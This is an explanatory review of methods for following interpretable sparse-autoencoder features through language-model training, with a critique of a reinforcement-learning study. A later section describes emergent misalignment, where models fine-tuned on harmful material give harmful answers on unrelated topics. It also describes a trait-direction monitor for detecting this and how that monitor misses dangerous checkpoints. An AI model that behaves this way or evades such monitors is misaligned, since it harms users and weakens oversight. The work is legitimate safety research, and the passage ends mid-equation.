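# Following the same interpretable features through a neural network's training

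## Checkpoints, feature dictionaries and why feature numbers do not carry over

A neural network's weights, the numbers that determine what it computes, start out random, and training adjusts them in many thousands of small steps until the network does its task well. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of what goes on inside such networks, can break a network's internal activity into thousands of simpler parts called features. People can often name a feature by what it is active on, such as legal citations or Korean text. Most of this work is on finished networks, but in the past few years several groups have applied the same tools to networks partway through training to find out when each feature appears, when it strengthens, and whether it later changes or vanishes.

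To claim that a feature grew between two points in training, researchers have to know which later feature matches the earlier one. Feature numbers don't show this because the tools that find features number them arbitrarily.

### Checkpoints and activations

A *checkpoint* is a saved copy of a model's weights at one point in training. The developers of most leading open models publish only the final one. Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training*, list Llama 3, Gemma 2 and Qwen 3 among the families with no public intermediate checkpoints. Research on training therefore relies on a few model families released for the purpose, above all Pythia. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023), in *Pythia*, trained and released language models in eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion weights, all trained on public text in the same order. They saved 154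 checkpoints of each model. The first is the random starting state at step 0, the next ten fall at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on, doubling up to 512, and the remaining 143 come every 1,000 steps until training ends at step 143,000. Each step covers about two million tokens (words or pieces of words), so for most of the run researchers can date an event only to within about two billion tokens.

Running text through a checkpoint produces *activations*, the intermediate numbers the network computes on the way to its output. Pythia is a transformer, the usual design for language models. In a transformer, each token has a vector that starts as the token's embedding, a learned list of numbers, and every layer adds its output to that vector. The running sum is the *residual stream*, which has 768 dimensions in Pythia-160M and 4,096 in Pythia-6.9B. The same sentence produces different vectors at step 1,000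 and step 100,000, and the aim is to describe that difference in terms a person can understand.

### Why single neurons will not do

Neurons, the individual numbers that a layer computes, are poor units of meaning to follow through training because many of them are active on several unrelated things. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) cite a neuron in an image model that responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. They also found a neuron in their own small language model that responds to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

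One proposed cause is *superposition*, the hypothesis that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own combination of neurons. This would work because few concepts are present at any one time. But training can favor neurons that respond to several concepts even without superposition. Bricken and colleagues give an example with a single on-off neuron and four equally common, mutually exclusive inputs, A to D, each with its own correct next token. If the neuron fires only on A, the model predicts the token after A perfectly but has to guess among three tokens the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If the neuron fires on either A or B, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.69. Training will tend to produce the mixed neuron because its loss is lower.

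If concepts lie along combinations of neurons, finding a concept means finding a direction in activation space, and there may be many more useful directions than dimensions. Finding these directions requires a separate method.

### The sparse autoencoder

A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a small network that learns a list of directions and rebuilds each activation vector from a few of them. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, write the standard version as

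$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{pre}}.$$

Here $x$ is the activation vector of one token, with $d$ dimensions. The encoder matrix $W_{\text{enc}}$ has $n$ rows, one for each feature, and $n$ is usually much larger than $d$. The vectors $b_{\text{pre}}$ and $b_{\text{enc}}$ are learned offsets, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. The result $z$ is the *code*, a list of $n$ numbers, most of them zero. The decoder matrix $W_{\text{dec}}$ has $n$ columns, and column $i$, written $d_i$, is the *decoder direction* of feature $i$: the vector that the feature adds to the reconstruction when it is active. The decoder step is therefore just a weighted sum,

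$$\hat{x} = b_{\text{pre}} + \sum_{i=1}^{n} z_i\, d_i .$$

The directions and their encoder make up a *dictionary*, and each numbered entry in it is a *feature*. We use *concept* for whatever the model itself represents, because a dictionary may miss a concept or spread it over several entries. Bricken and colleagues leave open whether models consist of features or features are a convenient description after the fact.

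The dictionary learns by minimising

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1 .$$

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is the sum of the sizes of all the activations in the code, weighted by the constant $\lambda$. Without a penalty like this, the problem has no useful answer, because with more directions than dimensions, the same vector can be written as a sum in infinitely many ways.

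The penalty has a side effect. It charges for the size of an activation as well as for its presence, and so pushes every active feature toward zero. Gao and colleagues prefer the TopK variant, which keeps the $k$ largest entries of the code, sets the others to zero and drops the penalty:

$$z = \mathrm{TopK}_k\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}})\big), \qquad \mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 .$$

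The number of active features per token, written $L_0$, is then $k$. In *Features have life history. And we should care*, Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026) use dictionaries with 64 features per dimension of the residual stream. For Pythia-160M that makes 49,152 features, of which 32 may be active on any one token. In another variant, JumpReLU, each feature has a learned threshold and counts as zero below it.

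In a ReLU dictionary, doubling a feature's encoder weights and halving the length of its decoder direction doubles its activation without changing the reconstruction. Researchers therefore usually fix every decoder direction at length one, so that $z_i$ measures how much feature $i$ adds to the vector.

### Unexplained variance

The usual score for a dictionary is its *unexplained variance*, or FVU (fraction of variance unexplained). It divides the reconstruction error by the error of a trivial guess that always answers with the average activation $\bar{x}$:

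$$\mathrm{FVU} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|x - \bar{x}\|_2^2}.$$

$\mathbb{E}$ is the average over tokens. A score of 0 means perfect reconstruction, and a score of 1 means the dictionary does no better than predicting the average activation for every token. The score can exceed 1, because a bad reconstruction can be further from the true activation than the average is. The denominator depends on the checkpoint because the spread of activations changes during training, so the same absolute error can give different scores at different checkpoints.

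A low score can also mislead. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) deals with models in which a single direction holds nearly all the variance. If that direction has a share $w_1$ of the total, the score splits into

$$\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{total}} = w_1\,\mathrm{FVU}_{1} + (1 - w_1)\,\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{content}},$$

where $\mathrm{FVU}_{1}$ covers the dominant direction and $\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{content}}$ everything else. A dictionary can rebuild the dominant direction almost exactly and so score well while it does badly on the rest. For Qwen-2.5-7B, an open language model, the dictionaries explained 99.96% of the total variance and still missed 33.0% of the content variance. Good reconstruction is no proof of meaningful features either. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely large dictionary with one active feature per token could rebuild everything perfectly,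 simply by having an entry for every possible vector, and would be of no interest to anyone.

### Why feature 12 is not feature 12

A neuron keeps its number through training because each step adds a small correction to the existing weights, so the weights that feed neuron 12 after a step are slightly altered versions of those that fed it before. Xu and colleagues bound how far activations can move. Let $G$ be the largest gradient that occurs, and let $L$ limit how fast activations can change as the weights change. If the learning rate is below $\epsilon/(LG)$, one step of gradient descent moves an activation by less than $\epsilon$. They call the assumptions idealised. The proof covers plain gradient descent, whereas Biderman and colleagues trained Pythia with Adam, an optimiser that rescales the gradient. Most of Pythia's public checkpoints are also 1,000 steps apart, over which the bound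 grows to $1{,}000\,\epsilon$. Each neuron can still be traced to its later self through the sequence of updates, but neuron 12 may well end up active on different text from before.

A dictionary has no such thread. Researchers fit it afterwards, to the activations of a checkpoint that already exists, and when they move to the next checkpoint they ordinarily begin again from random numbers. Nothing in the fitting procedure favours one order of entries over another. To see this, take a permutation matrix $P$, which reorders a list of $n$ items, and use it to shuffle a finished dictionary:

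$$W'_{\text{enc}} = P\,W_{\text{enc}}, \qquad b'_{\text{enc}} = P\,b_{\text{enc}}, \qquad W'_{\text{dec}} = W_{\text{dec}}\,P^{\top}.$$

ReLU and TopK both treat all entries alike, so the new code is the old one in a different order, $z' = Pz$. The reconstruction is $W_{\text{dec}}P^{\top}Pz + b_{\text{pre}}$, which equals the old $\hat{x}$ because $P^{\top}P$ is the identity matrix. The sum of the activations and the loss are also unchanged. This is the *reordering symmetry*. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, note that the entries "have no inherent ordering". A dictionary of 32,768 features, a size they use, has $32{,}768!$ equally good orderings, a number with more than 133,000 digits. The random start of the fitting run determines which one results.

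Neurons have the same symmetry. Paulo and Belrose observe that it holds for ordinary network layers in general, so neuron 12 in one model does not correspond to neuron 12 in a model trained from a different random start. Within one run, a neuron keeps its number only because its weights carry over from step to step. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) conclude that when dictionaries are fitted separately, a feature at step 0 of their training run has no relationship to the feature with the same number at step 600.

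Suppose that a model does not change between steps 10,000 and 11,000, and that a separate dictionary with three features is trained at each step. In the first dictionary, feature 1 is active on citations, feature 2 on Korean text and feature 3 on web requests. The second dictionary recovers exactly the same directions, but web requests are now feature 2 and Korean text is feature 3. If somebody uses a sample of Korean text to plot the *feature trajectory* of feature 2, its measured strength as a function of training step, the curve falls to zero. It falls only because the features were numbered differently, but it looks as though the model has lost its Korean feature.

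*Identity drift* is the general name for this fault, in which the same feature number or label comes to stand for different things at different checkpoints. Labels are as prone to it as numbers, because a researcher, or more often a language model, usually writes a feature's label from the passages on which it is most active at one checkpoint. Reusing the label at other checkpoints assumes that the feature still picks out the same kind of text.

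### Two kinds of training

Paulo and Belrose found that dictionaries trained on identical data from different random starts share only some of their features. Renumbering the features in a fresh dictionary is therefore not enough to match it to an earlier one, so it matters whether an observed change comes from the network's training or the dictionary's.

| | The model's training | The dictionary's training |
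|---|---|---|
| Weights that change | those of the language model | the encoder and decoder |
| Goal | predict the next token | rebuild activations from a few features |
| Input | text | activations from a checkpoint whose weights stay put |
| Length in Stecher and colleagues' study | 143,000 steps | 4,000 steps for each dictionary |

The terms are easy to confuse because training the language model and fitting the dictionary both involve steps and random seeds, and authors speak of features dying in both. For Gao and colleagues, a dead feature is a defective dictionary entry that wastes space because it has not been active on any of the last ten million tokens. When Stecher and colleagues report that a feature died, they mean that it was active at one checkpoint of the language model and has no counterpart at the next. They interpret this as a change in the model during training, but the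 counterpart could also be missing because the dictionary fit happened to come out differently.

Freezing the dictionary removes that ambiguity. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026), which studies models given further training on example answers, keeps the dictionary's weights fixed so that any change in the features' activity must come from the model. However, a dictionary fitted to the original model may not describe the altered one well.

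### Four ways to keep hold of a feature

Researchers have found four ways around the numbering problem. They differ in what they hold constant from one checkpoint to the next, and a method cannot detect changes in what it holds constant.

- Du and colleagues fit one dictionary and use it, frozen, to encode the activations of every checkpoint, which holds each feature's direction constant and gives all checkpoints a *fixed basis*.
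- Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, hold the code constant with a *crosscoder*, a sparse autoencoder for many checkpoints at once in which each token has a single shared code and each checkpoint has its own decoder directions.
- Xu and colleagues train a new dictionary for each checkpoint but start it from the finished dictionary of the checkpoint before, so that the only thing they fix is the starting point.
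- Stecher and colleagues train every dictionary independently, hold nothing constant, and afterwards match features by their *firing patterns* (the tokens on which a feature is active, and how strongly), which links them into chains, or *lineages*, across checkpoints.

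## Encoding every checkpoint with one frozen dictionary

With a fixed basis, any change in the code of a given text must come from the model, and researchers don't have to match features between checkpoints. An activation of 0.4 means the same step along the same direction at every checkpoint, so it makes sense to subtract an early value from a late one. Researchers can also take a direction that grew during training, add it to the model from before training, and check whether the behaviour changes in the same way. They need only one dictionary, whereas fitting one to each of Pythia's checkpoints would take 154.

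Using one frozen dictionary keeps each feature's direction and the rule for reading it the same at every checkpoint, but it doesn't guarantee that the feature tracks the same concept. A model can move a concept to another direction, or learn one that the dictionary has no entry for.

### The procedure

The work goes in this order:

1. Choose a set of texts and the token positions at which to read activations, and keep both for the whole study.
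2. Run every checkpoint on these texts and save the activations of one layer.
3. Standardise all the activations with one mean and one scale.
4. Fit a dictionary and freeze it.
5. Encode the activations of every checkpoint with the frozen dictionary and compare the codes.

Du and colleagues call their version Fixed-SAE Track. They standardise each activation as

$$\tilde{x} = \frac{x - \mu}{s},$$

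where $\mu$ is the mean activation over all checkpoints together and $s$ is the root-mean-square size. It matters that all checkpoints share these two numbers. Suppose that by the last checkpoint every activation has moved by the same vector $v$. If each checkpoint had its own mean, the last mean would have moved by $v$ too. Then $(x + v) - (\mu + v) = x - \mu$, and the shift would vanish before anyone encoded it. Separate scales would do similar damage. If activations doubled in length overall while one feature's contribution stayed the same, that feature would appear to have halved.

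### Which checkpoints to fit the dictionary on

In fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model, researchers often use a dictionary fitted to the first checkpoint because one already exists for the original model. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (OpenAI, 2025) fitted a dictionary of 2.1 million features to the GPT-4o base model on pre-training text, then used it to encode chats from later versions of the model. Because such a dictionary is ready before the run begins, researchers can use it to monitor training as it happens.

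*A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* fine-tunes Gemma 3 1B, a small open model from Google, separately on four tasks and uses Google's public dictionaries to compare each checkpoint with the starting model. On MultiNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, the feature codes changed more than the raw activations, as measured by cosine similarity to their starting values. After 2,000 training examples, the similarity at layer 22 was 0.960 for the raw activations and 0.557 for the feature codes. At layer 7, the two figures were 0.996 and 0.874.

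The paper takes the gap as evidence of a large change that is not visible in the raw activations. That may be right, but the two similarities are not on the same scale. Suppose each activation has a constant part of length 5 and a perpendicular part of length 1 that carries the content. If fine-tuning replaced the content part with one of the same length, perpendicular to both, the raw similarity would still be 25/26, or about 0.96. Once the encoder's offset had removed the constant part, the similarity of the remainder would be 0.

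Thresholds distort the results in the opposite direction, because in these JumpReLU dictionaries a tiny change in the model can push a feature below its threshold and remove it from the code. Comparing steps is safest within one layer, where the dictionary and its thresholds are the same. At layer 22, the code similarity fell at every measurement, from 0.740 after 400 examples to 0.557 after 2,000.

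Fitting the dictionary to the last checkpoint gives the features of the finished model, which are usually the ones people want to explain. But the dictionary fits earlier checkpoints less and less well, so a feature can seem to grow over training merely because the dictionary suits the later activations better. In *Learning to Read Out* (2026), a study of Pythia-160M's unembedding (the matrix that turns the model's final vector into scores for the next token), a dictionary fitted to the last checkpoint failed on the early ones. A dictionary fitted to the first checkpoint has the opposite bias and can make features appear to fade.

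Du and colleagues pool activations from all their checkpoints, which avoids favouring either end of training. However, they can't fit the dictionary until the whole run is finished, and if they later added a checkpoint and refitted, all the feature numbers would change. Pooling also weights each stretch of training by its number of checkpoints. Only 11 of Pythia's 154 checkpoints come from the first 512 steps, so an even pool would draw about 7% of its activations from those steps, and a concept that exists only then would have little influence on the fit.

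### Why the text must stay the same

Language models write text as well as read it, and training changes what they write. Let $a(m, D)$ be a feature's mean activation when checkpoint $m$ reads the texts $D$, and let $D_0$ and $D_T$ be the texts that the first and last checkpoints write themselves. If each checkpoint reads its own output, the change in the mean is

$$a(T, D_T) - a(0, D_0) = \big[a(T, D_0) - a(0, D_0)\big] + \big[a(T, D_T) - a(T, D_0)\big].$$

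Only the first bracket measures a change in how the model represents a given text, while the second measures a change in the text itself. In the run that Du and colleagues studied, the share of answers with a required tag rose from 9% to 53%. A feature active on those tags would have become much more common in the model's output even if the model's representation of the tags had not changed.

They avoid the problem by reading activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model has written anything. Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) do the same in *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, running 115 prompts on neutral topics through every checkpoint.

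Using fixed text also limits researchers to observing the features that the text activates. The last prompt token is a good place to study how a model is about to begin its answer, but a feature that matters halfway through a long calculation may not be active there.

### Trajectories and checkpoint summaries

Let $z_{j,i}^{(t)}$ be the activation of feature $i$ on token $j$ at checkpoint $t$, for $N$ tokens in all. The feature's trajectory is its mean activation plotted against the training step:

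$$\bar{a}_i(t) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} z_{j,i}^{(t)}.$$

Its *drift* is the difference between the last checkpoint and the first, and its *firing rate* is the share of tokens on which it is active:

$$\Delta_i = \bar{a}_i(T) - \bar{a}_i(0), \qquad r_i(t) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[z_{j,i}^{(t)} > 0\big].$$

The mean is the firing rate multiplied by the average strength on the tokens where the feature is active. A rise in the mean can therefore have two quite different causes. Take a feature whose activations on four tokens start at (0, 0, 0, 0.4):

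| Later activations | Mean | Firing rate | Mean when active | Drift | Mean absolute change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4) | 0.30 | 0.75 | 0.4 | +0.20 | 0.20 |
| (0, 0, 0, 1.2) | 0.30 | 0.25 | 1.2 | +0.20 | 0.20 |
| (0.4, 0, 0, 0) | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.20 |

A feature's mean activation across checkpoints doesn't show whether the feature became active on more tokens or stronger on the same ones. Suppose a feature is active on one of four tokens, with a mean activation of 0.10 and a firing rate of 0.25. If it becomes active at the same strength on two more tokens, the mean rises to 0.30 and the firing rate to 0.75. If it instead becomes three times as strong on the original token, the mean also rises to 0.30, but the firing rate stays at 0.25.

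The last row shows a more worrying case. The feature has stopped firing on the fourth token and now fires on the first, which may be a completely different word, yet the mean, the firing rate and the drift are the same as if nothing had changed. Averaging the absolute change on each token reveals the move, as does reading the passages on which the feature is active at each checkpoint.

A checkpoint summary describes all features at once. The fullest is the vector of means, $(\bar{a}_1(t), \dots, \bar{a}_n(t))$. Another is the overlap between the set $A_0$ of features active at the start and the set $A_t$ of those active at checkpoint $t$, which researchers usually measure as the Jaccard index:

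$$J(t) = \frac{|A_0 \cap A_t|}{|A_0 \cup A_t|}.$$

It is 1 when the sets are the same and 0 when they have no elements in common. Researchers also report the number of active features per token, $L_0$, and the unexplained variance, since a frozen dictionary may fit some checkpoints worse than others.

A short calculation connects drift to unexplained variance. Every standardised activation is the dictionary's reconstruction plus an error $e$. Averaging over tokens and subtracting the first checkpoint from the last gives

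$$\bar{x}(T) - \bar{x}(0) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \Delta_i\, d_i + \big[\bar{e}(T) - \bar{e}(0)\big],$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the mean standardised activation and $d_i$ the decoder direction of feature $i$. The drifts thus account for how the average activation moved, except for any movement of the average error. Researchers can compute that last term without extra training, and it would be a useful thing to report next to any list of drifting features.

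### Fixed-SAE Track on a reinforcement-learning run

Du and colleagues used the method to study how reinforcement learning changes a model that can already solve some mathematics problems. In this training, a grader scores the model's answers and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Their main model was Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, an open model with 28 layers and 1,536 dimensions. An answer earned the reward only if the number was correct and appeared inside an answer tag or box.

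The main run used GRPO, an algorithm that samples several answers to a problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The team saved 13 checkpoints, one every 50 steps from 0 to 600, and fitted a TopK dictionary to the pooled activations. The dictionary has 12,288 features, 32 of which are active at a time.

They found a small change near the output. With separate dictionaries at five depths, the largest drift of any feature was 0.013 at layers 6 and 13, 0.017 at layer 20, 0.032 at layer 24 and 0.060 at layer 27. Roughly ten features accounted for most of the change at layer 27. *SAE as a Crystal Ball* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a larger Qwen model, where ordinary fine-tuning on mathematics mainly shifted a small subset of features.

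The Jaccard index between the active features and those of the starting model fell steadily to 0.716. If both sets contain 32 features and share $o$ of them, the index is $o/(64 - o)$, so 0.716 corresponds to about 27 shared features. Training would then have replaced about five of the 32, or 17%. Du and colleagues describe the change as about 28% turnover, which is one minus the index, not the share of features replaced.

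To label each feature, the team looked at the generated tokens on which it was strongly active (above 0.5). The amplified features were active on arithmetic operators, the edges of LaTeX formulas, paragraph breaks and the beginnings of reasoning steps. The suppressed features were active on the objects and units in a problem and on connecting text. Du and colleagues conclude that a short run of reinforcement learning mostly changes how the model lays out its answer.

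The team fitted the dictionary to the last prompt token and measured drift there, but took the labels from tokens that the model generated afterwards. They don't report unexplained variance separately for generated tokens, so it is unclear how well the dictionary describes the text its labels come from.

In a second selection, the team chose features whose trajectories had a rank correlation with the training reward of at least 0.8 in absolute value. The amplified ones were again mostly formatting features, including one that fires on paragraph breaks, with a correlation of 0.93. However, any two quantities that rise steadily over 13 checkpoints will correlate strongly, so these figures add less support than they appear to.

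The smooth curves also make the timing look clearer than it is. About 86% of the total amplification happened before step 50, and the checkpoints are 50 steps apart, so most of the rise falls between the first two checkpoints. Telling whether it was gradual or sudden would require checkpoints every few steps.

### Steering the base model

Drift alone does not establish that the amplified features affect the answers. To test this, Du and colleagues added their directions to the starting model at layer 27:

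$$x' = x + \alpha \sum_{i \in S} d_i,$$

where $S$ is the set of amplified features and $\alpha$ the dose. They scored the answers in two ways. *Strict* accuracy requires the right number in the required format, while *lenient* accuracy requires only the right number. They also counted how many answers had a valid tag or box.

| Model | Strict accuracy | Lenient accuracy | Answers in the required format |
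|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.050 | 0.275 | 0.092 |
| Steered, dose 5 | 0.075 | 0.250 | 0.317 |
| Steered, dose 10 | 0.192 | 0.333 | 0.600 |
| Steered, dose 15 | 0.117 | 0.200 | 0.467 |
| Steered, dose 20 | 0.000 | 0.008 | 0.033 |
| After reinforcement learning | 0.175 | 0.308 | 0.533 |

At a dose of 10, the steered model did about as well as the trained one. Steering along random directions produced no such peak. Much of the improvement measured by the grader came from the model putting answers it could already find into the rewarded format.

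The abstract's claim that steering recovers "around 80%" of the gain from reinforcement learning does not follow from this table. Strict accuracy rose by 0.142 with steering and by 0.125 with training, so steering recovered 114% of the gain. The corresponding figures are 115% for the required format and 176% for lenient accuracy. The confidence intervals imply a test of 120 problems, on which the starting model got 6 right by the strict standard, the steered model 23 and the trained model 21. The lenient scores correspond to 33, 40 and 37 correct answers, differences too small to mean much. The dose of 10 was also the best of four tried, which biases its results slightly upward. The results support the conclusion that steering reproduced the gain in format, but they don't justify putting a percentage on it.

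Random directions are also a rather weak control. By the calculation above, the directions, each weighted by its drift, add up to roughly the difference between the two models' average activations. Adding the amplified directions to the starting model may therefore work largely because it pushes activations toward the trained model's average. Adding the difference between the two averages would do the same without a dictionary, but Du and colleagues do not report a comparison with this simpler method.

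*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tests dictionaries whose encoder or decoder is frozen rather than trained. In two sets of results, the best of these scored 12% and 13% lower than fully trained dictionaries on explained variance. They scored less than 5% lower on probing (predicting a property of the text from one or a few features) and causal editing. A successful intervention is therefore good evidence that a direction affects behaviour, but much weaker evidence that the dictionary has found the model's own concepts.

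### Removing the arithmetic features

Du and colleagues also ran the opposite test, removing features from the trained model by subtracting their contribution wherever they were active. They selected a set of arithmetic features using four criteria, including activity on hard problems and amplification across several test sets. Removing this set cut lenient accuracy from 0.358 to 0.242 on GSM8K, a collection of school-level word problems, and from 0.208 to 0.117 on the harder MATH-500. Removing a set of formatting features changed accuracy by at most 0.008, though little change would be expected in a score that ignores format. Removing the arithmetic features lowered accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by only 0.02.

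None of the six arithmetic features that the paper lists by number is among those it names as changing most. Ranking features by drift alone would have found the formatting features and missed features that the model needs for its calculations. Adding the arithmetic features to the starting model raised accuracy by only 0.06 at best, while reinforcement learning raised it by about 0.34.

Other experiments support the view that training mainly drew out existing ability. The team collected 29 problems that a related model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. When they sampled 64 answers to each problem from the model before reinforcement learning, it solved all 29 at least once. Showing the starting model a few worked examples in the prompt raised its GSM8K score from 0.396 to 0.748, close to the 0.760 it reached through training. The resulting shift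 in features correlated with the drift at 0.46. But when the team continued training for another 2,000 steps, lenient accuracy rose from 0.300 to 0.408. A change of format cannot explain that rise, so longer training seems to have improved the model's reasoning somewhat.

### How much the trajectories leave out

The unexplained variance in the main run rose only slightly, from 0.521 at the start to 0.539 at the end, so the dictionary fits the last checkpoint nearly as well as the first. But it misses about half the variance of the activations at every checkpoint, and no trajectory covers that half. In *From Weights to Features*, Ning, Xue and colleagues (2026) found that the public dictionaries for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct explained only about 57% of the variance on their data. They considered this inadequate and trained their own, which explained about 90%. Percentages for different models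 and token positions are not strictly comparable, but supporting the claim that reinforcement learning changed little outside formatting would require a dictionary that covers more of the variance.

Du and colleagues also take the fact that the number of active features stayed at 32 throughout as a sign that the dictionary had not broken down. A TopK dictionary with $k = 32$ keeps 32 entries for any activations, so the count is not evidence either way. It would be informative for a ReLU or JumpReLU dictionary.

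The fixed number can also make features look suppressed when they haven't changed. If a formatting feature grows strong enough to enter the top 32, another feature drops out, even if the model represents that feature exactly as before. Suppose feature A is in last place with a score of 0.30 and training raises feature B from 0.20 to 0.50. Feature A's activation falls to zero, although its score is still 0.30. Some of the apparent loss of problem content may be due to this displacement, which comparing the scores before the TopK step would reveal.

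The team repeated the analysis with ReLU and JumpReLU dictionaries, which do not force features to compete, and formatting again rose while content fell. But these dictionaries had more than 5,000 features active at once, so they were hardly sparse, and their directions were no more similar to those of the sparse dictionaries than chance would predict.

Among the three sparse types of dictionary that Du and colleagues tried, the most amplified directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.30 with their closest counterparts in another dictionary, against about 0.05 for random directions. They call this agreement substantial, but a cosine of 0.30 means an angle of about 73 degrees. The general description of the change depends much less on the choice of dictionary than any individual feature does.

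Agreement between training algorithms was moderate. The team compared the drifts of all features under GRPO, a stronger version of GRPO, and two simpler algorithms, REINFORCE and RLOO. The mean rank correlation was 0.42, and every pairwise correlation was positive. Between GRPO and REINFORCE, the most suppressed features overlapped with a Jaccard index of 0.61, but the most amplified features overlapped with an index of only 0.28. This is a concern because the paper's main finding is about amplification. In models with 3 and 7 billion weights, the amplified features were again related to formatting, but the removal tests at those sizes were inconclusive.

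Drift sizes cannot be compared between the paper's tables. The comparison by layer gives 0.060 as the largest drift of any feature at layer 27, but in the comparison between algorithms, the feature for arithmetic operators drifts by 0.47 in one GRPO run, 0.81 in another and 0.16 under REINFORCE. These values cannot be on the same scale as the 0.060, and the paper does not explain the difference. Readers can still compare signs and rankings within each table.

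### Monitoring fine-tuning for emergent misalignment

A fixed basis is also useful during a training run. *Emergent misalignment* is the tendency of a model fine-tuned on narrow harmful material, such as bad medical advice, to give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. Testing for it at every checkpoint takes a lot of compute, because the model has to write many answers and another model has to grade them. Nghiem and colleagues tried to predict the test results from activations alone.

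Their basis has only seven directions, for honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), sycophancy and confidence. For each trait they wrote five system prompts that encourage it and five that discourage it, and paired each with 30 questions. They then took the difference between the two mean activations in the original model and scaled it to length one:

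$$u_k = \frac{\bar{h}_k^{+} - \bar{h}_k^{-}}{\|\bar{h}_k^{+} - \bar{h}_k^{-}\|}.$$

At each checkpoint they averaged the activations from the 115 neutral prompts, projected the average onto the seven directions, and subtracted the original model's values. Each language model had its own statistical model, which converted the seven differences into a predicted rate of misaligned answers. The monitor raised an alarm when that rate exceeded 6%.

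The team fine-tuned four open models of 7 to 9 billion weights. They calibrated the monitor on four datasets and tested it on three others, with 468 checkpoints in all. The direct behavioural test classed 217 of these as dangerous and 251 as safe. For comparison, they fitted a sparse autoencoder with 256 features to each original model and used the drift of its features in the same way.

| Input to the monitor | Dangerous checkpoints missed (of 217) | False alarms (of 251) |
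|---|---|---|
| Seven trait directions | 4 | 5 |
| Seven main directions of activation change | 39 | 5 |
| Size of the change in mean activation | 52 | 5 |
| 256-feature dictionary | 69 | 50 |

The seven trait directions did far better than the dictionary, even though the table shows the dictionary's best result from three statistical models. The trait directions had an advantage partly because Nghiem and colleagues chose the traits with misalignment in mind. Seven directions for unrelated qualities such as humour and formality missed 36.9% of dangerous checkpoints, and seven random directions missed 43.9%.

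However, the result is weak evidence about larger dictionaries. The activations have 3,584 or 4,096 dimensions, so a dictionary with 256 entries compresses them heavily, whereas a sparse autoencoder usually has many more features than dimensions. OpenAI's dictionary for GPT-4o is about 8,000 times as large. Nghiem and colleagues also trained their dictionary on a small sample, in a few seconds per model.

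They also encoded the average activation instead of averaging the codes, which gives a different result because ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. If a feature's scores before the ReLU are −1, −1, −1 and 2 on four prompts, its codes average 0.5. But the scores average −0.25, so encoding the average activation gives zero. A feature that responds strongly to only a few prompts, as sparse features are supposed to, can therefore disappear. Projection onto a trait direction avoids this problem because it is linear.

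The experiments also showed that total drift is a poor indicator of danger. Nghiem and colleagues fine-tuned the same models separately on dangerous and harmless answers to the same questions about extreme sports. In the Llama model, harmless training moved the activations 72% as far as dangerous training did. Yet across all four models, harmless training left the rate of misaligned answers below 0.5%, while dangerous training raised it to between 7.4% and 26.4%.

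The monitor gave little advance warning. In 24 runs that became dangerous, it raised the alarm before the behavioural test in four, at the same checkpoint in 16, and later in four. It is mainly useful for screening, because it takes little compute. It needs recalibrating when conditions change much. The main experiments used LoRA, a technique that trains a small set of added weights. When the team trained all the weights instead, the monitor missed more than a fifth of dangerous checkpoints. The version that performed best in the main test missed all 55 dangerous checkpoints when applied without calibration to a Qwen model with 14 billion weights.

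### Limiting drift during training

Ning and colleagues use drift in a frozen dictionary to control training. They study continual learning, in which a model learns one task after another and tends to forget the earlier ones. The usual remedy, elastic weight consolidation (EWC), penalises changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks. But a single weight may serve many concepts, so protecting it for one task can interfere with learning the next.

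Ning and colleagues limit the drift of features instead. They use the mean absolute change, so increases and decreases cannot cancel out:

$$\delta_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \big| z_{j,i}^{\text{now}} - z_{j,i}^{\text{base}} \big|.$$

Each feature gets a score $m_i$ between 0 and 1 for how much the new task uses it, based on how active the feature and its ten nearest neighbours in the dictionary are on the task's text. Features that the task does not use should drift by at most $\varepsilon_s$, and features that it does use should drift by at least $\varepsilon_p m_i$. The minimum is there because a model could otherwise avoid forgetting by learning nothing. The training loss becomes

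$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \frac{\beta}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (1 - m_i)\max(0,\, \delta_i - \varepsilon_s)^2 + \frac{\alpha}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max(0,\, \varepsilon_p m_i - \delta_i)^2,$$

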